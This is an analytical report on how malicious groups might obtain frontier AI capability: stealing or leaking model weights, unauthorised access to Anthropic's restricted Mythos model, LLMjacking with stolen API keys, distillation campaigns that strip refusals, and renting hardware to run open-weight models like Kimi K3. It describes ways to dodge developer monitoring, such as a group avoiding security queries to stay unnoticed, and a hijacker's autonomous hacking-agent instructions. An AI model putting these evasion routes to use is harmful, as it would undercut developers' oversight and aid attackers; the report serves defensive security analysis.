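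The main remedy is to divide the information so that nobody knows all of it. That conflicts with how research usually works, since good ideas often come from combining several projects. At the top level of security, the company might have to stop remote work, restrict travel and even house researchers on site. An organisation could reasonably protect its weights strongly and its secrets less strongly. That seems like the right priority for keeping a model away from a small malicious group, except for secrets that would make a published model much more dangerous.

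### How file size helps the defender

RAND assumed that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits. The minimum time to send a file is its size divided by the connection speed, so a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second.

A developer can turn an overnight theft into one that takes three months by limiting how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. This gives defenders many more chances to notice the traffic and stop it, and the developer may have a better model by the time the theft is complete.

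The same limit does almost nothing to protect secrets. A long technical memo of 100 kilobytes takes less than a second to send, even on the slow connection. If an employee can explain the idea in two sentences, they can pass it on without using the network.

Whether the limit is practical depends on how much other data the machines must send out. If 1,000 people use a model at once and each receives 50 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes a token, they need a total of 1.6 megabits a second. A thief who took over a connection of exactly that speed, cutting off every user, would need 58 days to send out a terabyte. With 100,000 users, the service needs 160 megabits a second, and the thief could send out the same amount in 14 hours. Images and video would raise the requirement much further. The developer can reduce the problem by limiting each machine separately and by checking that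 outgoing data is really text for users.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it needn't get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. Judging by the arithmetic above, both could be right about different systems. A model that only answers questions in text sends out very little data compared with its size. Researchers who regularly move whole models between data centres need fast connections, which a thief could try to use. Anthropic included early limits of this kind in its 2025 protections and expected to lower them over time.

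A model's size isn't a complete defence, even where network limits hold. Engineers routinely store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, which can shrink the file to a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte model shrunk to 250 gigabytes would take 23 days to copy out instead of 93. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive, so developers need to control who can enter the building and what they can connect to the machines, as well as limiting the network.

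### Leaks and thefts so far

A 2024 RAND study counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model.

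In both cases, the developer had given the weights to outsiders and someone passed them on, so no break-in was needed. Even level 5 security on the developer's own servers would not have prevented either leak. The leaks also show that a developer completely loses control of weights once they are out. A watermark can help a company identify whose model it is looking at, but it can't bring the copies back. The leaks are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to steal weights that have never left a developer's systems.

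Hackers have stolen source code from some of the largest technology companies. RAND cites Lapsus$, whose theft of source code Microsoft confirmed in 2022. Lapsus$ was a loose group of extortionists, several of them teenagers, with no known government backing. The stolen code didn't contain instructions for building a frontier model, but the theft shows that a small group can break into a company with an enormous security budget.

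*Documents.* Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors said that over about a year he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his own account while secretly working for two Chinese AI start-ups, one of which he had founded. A document advertising his company's services said the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023. Ding allegedly told an investigator he had no intention of leaving, but he resigned soon afterwards, and police arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

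The files that the Google employee copied described the infrastructure for training large models. They would be valuable to a company or state that was about to build a data centre, but nearly useless to a terrorist cell. He copied documents for a year at a company as experienced as Google before he was caught, so developers can't assume that they would notice other thefts by insiders quickly.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker took details of the company's technology from those discussions but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public. They didn't inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

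In the most recent case, OpenAI found a small hidden recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building, but no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

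Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They suggested he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government, or both, though the complaint doesn't accuse him of spying. On 19 October a judge ordered him held without bail, and no court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

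If the allegations are true, the recording device suited its target, because it could capture an executive explaining why the last training run went well, though not a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had listed surveillance inside the office as a threat to secrets, and some of their experts said that a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call. OpenAI found this device about two days after its installation, which The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* dates to around 28 September. Google took much longer to discover Ding, though nobody outside the investigation knows whether there were earlier devices at OpenAI.

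### What it means that no theft is known

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its developer. This is some evidence that such thefts are hard or rare, but its strength depends on how likely the public would be to hear about one.

Suppose someone initially thought there was a 30% chance that a thief had already taken such a model. The lack of any public report of a theft should lower that estimate to about 8% if thefts become public 80% of the time, but only to about 26% if they become public 20% of the time. The people who know most about secret attacks tend to favour the lower disclosure rate, at least for attacks by states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most sophisticated, long-running intrusions go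 undetected for years.

Some thieves are more likely to be discovered than others. An activist who steals weights to publish them will reveal the theft, and a criminal who wants a ransom at least has to tell the company. A seller has to find buyers, some of whom may be undercover police. The lack of public reports of theft is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading closed model to publish it, weaker evidence about private sales, and much weaker evidence about governments. Governments would keep a theft quiet, and so would a group preparing a biological attack, which might leave no public trace until it was ready.

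The companies have their own reasons not to disclose breaches. OpenAI's forum breach stayed out of the news for more than a year, even though the company had detected it. A developer may also find signs of an intruder without being able to tell what the intruder copied.

A record of no thefts, even if accurate, could mean either that the defences work or that few malicious groups have tried. Until recently they had little reason to try. Earlier models offered limited help with mass killing, and anyone who wanted to use one without being monitored could often download something nearly as good. If a closed model became much better at designing pathogens than any downloadable one, more groups would have a motive to steal it, and the past record would be a poor guide to how well the same defences would hold.

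If a theft goes undetected, defenders also plan their repairs around a head start they no longer have. A developer that suspects a theft can still reduce the harm by telling them promptly, even when it can't prove what the thief took, because they would then know to hurry.

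## Reaching or copying a closed model without its weights

A group can benefit from a closed model without holding its weights. It can use the model itself through somebody else's account for as long as the access lasts. It can also distil the model, which means training its own model to imitate the closed one, and nobody else can switch off that imitation.

### The Mythos side door

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at attacking software for general release. It gave access to 11 outside launch partners and about 40 other organisations through its Glasswing programme. A small group of unauthorised users gained access the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report of 21 April.

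The members gathered information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they guessed the model's online location with the help of information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. When Bloomberg published its story, they had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

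The group used Mythos for simple test websites, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions no cyberattacks, though Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The group avoided asking the model about security so that Anthropic wouldn't notice the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The mention of a report suggests that Anthropic may not have detected the access through its own monitoring.

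The weights never left Anthropic's control, so better protection for them would have made no difference. The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели* quotes the head of one cybersecurity company, via the BBC, as saying that the incident was probably a misuse of access and not a classic hack. David Lindner, the security chief of another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". An example with invented odds shows why he might think so. If each authorised person has a one in 1,000 chance of letting somebody else in, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and 86% with 2,000. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but this was a guess.

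Two weeks would have been plenty of time for a criminal group to get working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had exploits that worked by morning. A group doing the same through the contractor's environment would have sent the kind of request Anthropic has most reason to look for. This group used Mythos only for websites, so the case doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would have caught a group seeking exploits.

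### Hijacked keys and servers

Most unauthorised use involves less famous models and takes less effort. A business that builds AI into its products usually identifies itself with an API key, a long password that its software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the business's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

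The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy had received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses by the time Symantec published its findings on 21 October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. Most of the requests checked which models were available, tried stolen keys or looked for exposed settings files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*.

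One attacker mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it the complete instructions for an automated hacking tool. The instructions described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model was supposed to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The decoy recorded the instructions without running them. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec didn't say how many attackers sent the requests or how many victims the tool had compromised. The 127,000 figure therefore measures interest in other people's AI models and is weak evidence of how often anyone gets one.

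Other decoys attracted similar attention. An internet scanning service found the decoy described in Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* within three hours, and the decoy received more than 113,000 requests over the following month. Only 23% of them specifically targeted AI, so much of the traffic was probably the scanning that any exposed computer receives. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers traced that campaign to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at a 40 to 60% discount. A group with no hacking skill could buy access from such a marketplace.

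What the hijacker gains depends on the target. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Hijacking one of these gives a group free hardware and some anonymity, but generally only a model it could have downloaded anyway. A stolen key to a commercial service gives the group access to frontier models.

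Attackers steal access to AI models partly to avoid paying for it. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers call the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. The researchers also found a server used to organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. In the incidents that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2026, fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million. But heavy use attracts attention. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a network of hijacked computers that made millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials.

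A group that wants advice needs far less. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, $100,000 buys five billion tokens, while 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $200. Even a poor group could pay that honestly, so a stolen account would mainly give it a false identity. Spending $200 is also unlikely to trigger an alarm, so the developer has to look at what people are asking, which it can do because every question passes through its machines. In one report on misuse, Anthropic analysed 13,873 observations of malicious activity. Such a record can't include misuse that nobody noticed, but if a thief ran stolen weights in private, the developer would have no observations at all.

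A stolen account doesn't turn off the model's refusals either. Symantec's attacker tried to get around them by claiming that reading passwords was normal development work, but no model received the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether this would have worked. Google's findings are more worrying. Its researchers found a server running AI agents connected to several frontier models and to local ones. The agents compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. This is the shortcut from patch to attack in Landolt and colleagues' model. By November Google had seen attackers run the whole process without a human, which it had not yet seen in September.

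Requests to compare two versions of a program look much like legitimate security work, so a developer can't refuse them all without also refusing defenders. Questions about making a virus deadlier are easier to spot. The most valuable accounts to steal may therefore belong to people a developer trusts with a less restricted model. OpenAI gives vetted security specialists its most permissive models for cyber work. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* reports that in April 2026 the company told these specialists to switch to passkeys or physical security keys, which are harder to steal than passwords.

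### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at programming. It prepares 50,000 programming tasks, sends them to a stronger model and stores the answers, including any reasoning that model shows. It throws out bad answers, such as programs that don't run, and trains its own model on the rest.

The stronger model is the teacher and the other is the student. For each task, training adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, one token at a time. The error for a token is usually measured as −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. The error is about 3.0 when p is 5% and about 0.7 when p is 50%. Training lowers the total error over all the stored answers, and if the tasks were varied enough, the student also improves at tasks that weren't among them.

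The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and the student learns from the scores. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude in this way. A student trained on scores may find solutions that the teacher wouldn't have written, because it isn't limited to imitating the teacher's wording.

Training on a closed model's answers best transfers skills that are visible in those answers, such as breaking a problem into steps or choosing when to run a piece of software. It doesn't reveal the model's weights, its structure or the developer's unpublished training methods, and it transfers little of the model's knowledge of subjects the questions didn't cover. The model being trained must also be capable enough already, because a very small one can imitate an expert's tone without being able to reproduce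 the expert's reasoning.

Distillation transfers refusals poorly. A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals, and a company collecting useful answers has little reason to keep those examples. Anthropic expects models distilled without permission to lose most of the originals' protections, and says this could spread dangerous capabilities. That expectation is reasonable, though the student's developer could add its own safeguards.

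### The campaigns and the accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 (about 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an enthusiastic programmer could easily match, so no single account had to look strange. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because many accounts were sending similar requests about the same few skills. It says it identified the companies from technical records, in some cases with confirmation from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start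 copying a model almost as soon as it appears, and the remaining delay is the time needed to collect enough answers and train on them.

The US government took up the complaint in a White House memo in April. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in the memo, which is quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. OpenAI had also accused Chinese firms earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

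The most detailed official accusation followed in September, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across ..." from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it made training a frontier model much quicker and cheaper.

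Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) also reports that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

Some of the advisory's details are wrong, however. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the dates as printed can't be right. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already publicly released. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's records partly support, but they are a reason not to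 rely on every detail.

It is also hard to tell how much the copying helped. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so a few billion tokens of answers are a tiny share of the training data. They may still matter a lot, because developers use them in the last stages of training, when a small amount of very good data can change what a model does. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Yet if each exchange were 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $20, all 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's count would cost about $320,000. The copier saves money mainly because somebody else paid to develop the original model.

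China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claim in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Whether distillation is theft at all is disputed, as Fortune (2026) noted when covering Anthropic's post. Anthropic itself describes the technique as legitimate and widely used, since developers distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. It objects to the false accounts, the broken terms of service and the scale. American companies have also copied one another. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale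 campaigns*.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the evidence. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories doesn't show that these restrictions have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. It also argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Training on a model's answers does take such chips, but collecting the answers takes hardly any hardware on the distiller's side.

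The agencies want developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly worsen the answers they give suspected distillers. Worse answers could spoil a training set, but legitimate customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get them too, without knowing why. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had already doubted in May that the government's plans would frighten China's laboratories.

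### What a small group gains

All six companies in the advisory have engineers and large amounts of computing power. A malicious group could afford the questions but not the training run that turns the answers into a near-frontier model. It could instead train a published model a little further on a few thousand answers. That needs much less hardware and is probably the best case for distillation as a direct route.

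The closed model is most likely to refuse the very questions the group cares about. If the group can get past the refusals, it already has the answers, and training a second model on them adds little except a copy it can keep using after the closed model's developer shuts its account. If it can't, it can only collect harmless answers, and some of the general skill they teach might carry over to harmful tasks. But if the published model's developer has already distilled the same closed model with far more data and better engineers, a few thousand extra answers probably won't add much.

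Once the group has a working account, its lag is close to zero. The group with access to Mythos was even ahead of the public. The developer can end the access at any time, but it can't take back what the group has already saved. One undisturbed night may be enough to find software flaws, while a biological weapon could take months of laboratory work, and the group would have new questions each time something went wrong. If the developer had an independent 30% chance each month of noticing the group and cutting it off, the group would have about a 12% chance of lasting six months on one account. Cutting the group off may only delay it, because it could look for another account, but each new account gives somebody another chance to notice.

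None of this gives the group a lead, since an account provides the same model that other customers are using.

Distillation by others can help the group more than its own attempts would, because several of the accused companies publish their weights. The group can wait for those weights and download them, without querying the closed model or owning a cluster. If distillation cut the lag of published models from 12 months to four, for instance, defenders who need ten months to prepare would be exposed for six months, as in the earlier example, instead of not at all. The actual reduction may be much smaller than eight months, and it depends on what these companies choose to publish.

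## Open-weight release and the cost of running a published model

A malicious group that can't steal a closed model or keep an account on one can wait until someone publishes an equally capable model. The group then needs only the hardware to run it. The length of the wait and the cost of the hardware are both easier to estimate than the odds of a successful theft.

### How long the wait is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day in the period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It counted the time since that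 date as the day's lag.

Epoch's "not clearly better" standard is generous to open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples its test results many times and recalculates every score. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

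For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in April 2026, had a best-estimate score of 151.6. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the 5% rule it may well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro too.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project by yaroslavvb (2026), uses a different index and a simpler rule. It measures an open-weight model's lag from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By that measure GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

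These indexes mix many skills, some of little use to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the lag for hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. It also tested them on simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

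On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. That slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, since on the network it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which wasn't at the frontier for hacking even when it came out.

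In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2), scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 alone has lags of 3.4, 4 and nearly 7 months, depending on the test. The longest lag comes from the longest task, as one would expect if open-weight models are slightly less reliable. If one model completed each step of an attack 97% of the time and another 92%, they would look similar on a test of single steps. But over 32 steps in a row, the first would succeed about 38% of the time and the second about 7%. AISI can't say whether the models stalled because they didn't know how to hack the next machine or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

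Public tests also overstate how well open-weight models perform. These models tend to do worse on private tests, so Epoch thinks their developers may tune them harder for well-known ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight. However, some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers often use other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

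The true lag may also be longer because developers don't release everything they build. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, so models that companies keep private don't count towards the frontier.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag in hacking of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so that lag had narrowed by the middle of 2026. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, also described a narrowing lag, of four to eight months. But Epoch's general figure rose from an average of three months in 2023–2025 to four months in 2026. Each hacking estimate depends on only one or two models, so a single release can move it by months.

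All these figures describe how long it took to match past closed models. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its results don't predict when an open-weight model will match them. A group waiting for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos might wait four months or well over a year, and the length of the exposure window depends heavily on that wait.

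### Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering its Kimi K3 model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts that uses only a few at a time. For each token, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, so only about 104 billion parameters are active.

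Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, reports results close to those of the best closed models on many general tests. The model scored 93.5% on a set of very hard science questions, against 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on some programming tests. Moonshot chose the tests and, for some of them, ran the competing models itself.

The results for hacking were quite different. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before the weights, reports a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Part of it used ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and has to turn it into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American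 models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result in the test is running any code the attacker likes on the target, which the most capable models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and K3 managed for none.

K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. A 10% success rate can still be useful to a criminal group, because the group can try many companies. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the group about an 88% chance of succeeding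 at least once.

Real networks are harder to attack than this one, which had no staff watching for intruders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and whose designers had deliberately left a path through it. The 88% is therefore an upper estimate of what K3 could do to companies with even modest defences. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, also found limits to K3's abilities. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but it completed none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set.

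It is odd that K3 is so close to the frontier in science and so far behind in hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. The US government had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, and a distiller can't copy answers that the other model refuses to give. Moonshot's notes slightly support this explanation. In an in-house programming test that included some security tasks, Fable 5 refused or handed over to a weaker model on 14 of 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. If the explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also keep some dangerous skills out of the open-weight models that other companies distil from them. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's training came from Claude, and the company may have put less effort into hacking.

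The joint evaluation may still understate what K3 adds for an attacker. To measure the most the closed American models could do, the institutes switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting anything in the tests. An attacker might reasonably prefer a weaker model that never refuses to a stronger one that often does.

GLM-5.3 followed a few months later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this time Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by roughly two weeks because of the risk of cyberattacks. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat every other model on one measure of finding exploitable flaws. Two weeks is long enough to warn a few large software companies but far too short for most organisations to install those companies' updates.

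Epoch has since used the published model, GLM-5.3, to build attacks on Firefox from the browser's own security fixes. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users in the next update. Given such fixes, GLM-5.3 produced attacks that work after a single click, for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had used Mythos to find and repair hundreds of flaws in the same browser. Those repairs protect people once they update, but until then each one can also help anyone with a good enough model build an attack.

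### What it costs to run

Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators (specialised AI chips), downloaded K3 the day after its release and found that the files came to 1.56 terabytes. That is more than the 1.4 terabytes that 2.8 trillion parameters should take up at four bits each. The accelerators in many data centres have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take 20 of them to hold the files, compared with 18 for the smaller estimate. The model would need further memory to run.

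Even 20 chips aren't enough with the method in Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), which gives each chip an equal slice of every layer. The number of chips has to divide evenly into two of the model's dimensions, 96 and 7,168, so the only options are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each slice would be about 98 gigabytes with 16 chips, which is too big to fit on one chip, but only about 49 gigabytes with 32. Hyperstack therefore used 32 Nvidia H100s, which rented for $2 each per hour, or $64 in total. The model was answering questions 11 minutes after it started loading.

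That was a "spot" price, for spare machines that the company can take back whenever another customer wants them. Hyperstack also had a reason to make the job look easy. For example, it advertised that the model could still read a million tokens at once, but its own log recorded memory for only about 140,000, shared among all users. That is still around 100,000 words, enough for most purposes.

Newer chips have more memory, so a group would need fewer of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used free program for running models, says K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, as Hyperstack reported before the release. A large group of closely connected chips produces more answers for the money when many customers are using it. The recommendation therefore suits a company that sells access to K3,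 but a malicious group with a handful of users can use fewer chips.

The table gives the cost of both arrangements, with $3 as an assumed price for chips that nobody will take back at short notice.

| Arrangement | Per hour | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chips at $2 (Hyperstack's test) | $64 | $46,000 | $561,000 |
| 64 chips at $2 | $128 | $92,000 | $1.12 million |
| 64 chips at $3 | $192 | $138,000 | $1.68 million |

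Few groups would need a year of continuous use. RAND's second class of attacker, a single professional with about $10,000, could rent the smaller arrangement for six and a half days. Its third class, with $1 million, could rent it for 21 months. A group working on a biological weapon over many months could rent the machines for four hours a week, because downloading and starting the model takes less than an hour. Six months of this would cost about $6,700. A lone individual with some savings could pay that, and a wealthy cult or a criminal gang could easily afford it.

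The group would also need someone who can connect four machines to work as one, which used to be a rare skill. Hyperstack's guide explains the steps, and vLLM offers ready-made packages. The setup is still fiddly, but a capable programmer could probably manage it in a few days, with another AI model to help when something broke.

Smaller models need much less hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they would take up about 377 gigabytes and fit on one machine with eight H100s, which rents for about $16 an hour. A group willing to wait longer may be able to work entirely on its own computer, without renting hardware. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier, so the wait would be the main drawback.

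### Using somebody else's copy

The cheapest way to use a published model is to let another company run it. Many companies, including the models' developers, host open-weight models and charge by the token. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens of output for GLM-5.3. At that price, the 5,000 long answers in the previous section's example, which total ten million tokens, would cost $44 plus a small charge for the questions. Producing the same number of tokens from K3 on 32 rented chips would take 28 hours and cost about $1,800, assuming the chips generate 100 tokens a second in total.

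Renting bare machines costs the group more but gives it privacy. A company that hosts a model can read customers' requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A company that rents out bare machines usually sees only who is paying and how heavily the machines are being used.

A company that hosts an open-weight model has much less power over a customer than the developer of a closed model does. If Anthropic bans someone from Claude, that person has no legitimate way to get it elsewhere. A customer banned by one host of GLM-5.3 can switch to another the same day, or rent machines and run the model themselves. Some hosts promise not to keep records of what customers send. Honest businesses have good reasons to want this, but it would suit a malicious group just as well. Nothing prevents a host from offering a version with the safeguards removed.

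Price still matters for attacks that use a lot of tokens. AISI spent about $85 on each long hacking run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far in a run, but an attacker could run it about 700 times for the $850 that ten Opus runs cost. If one success in a hundred is enough for an attack, the cheaper model may be more dangerous.

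### Removing safeguards and removing knowledge

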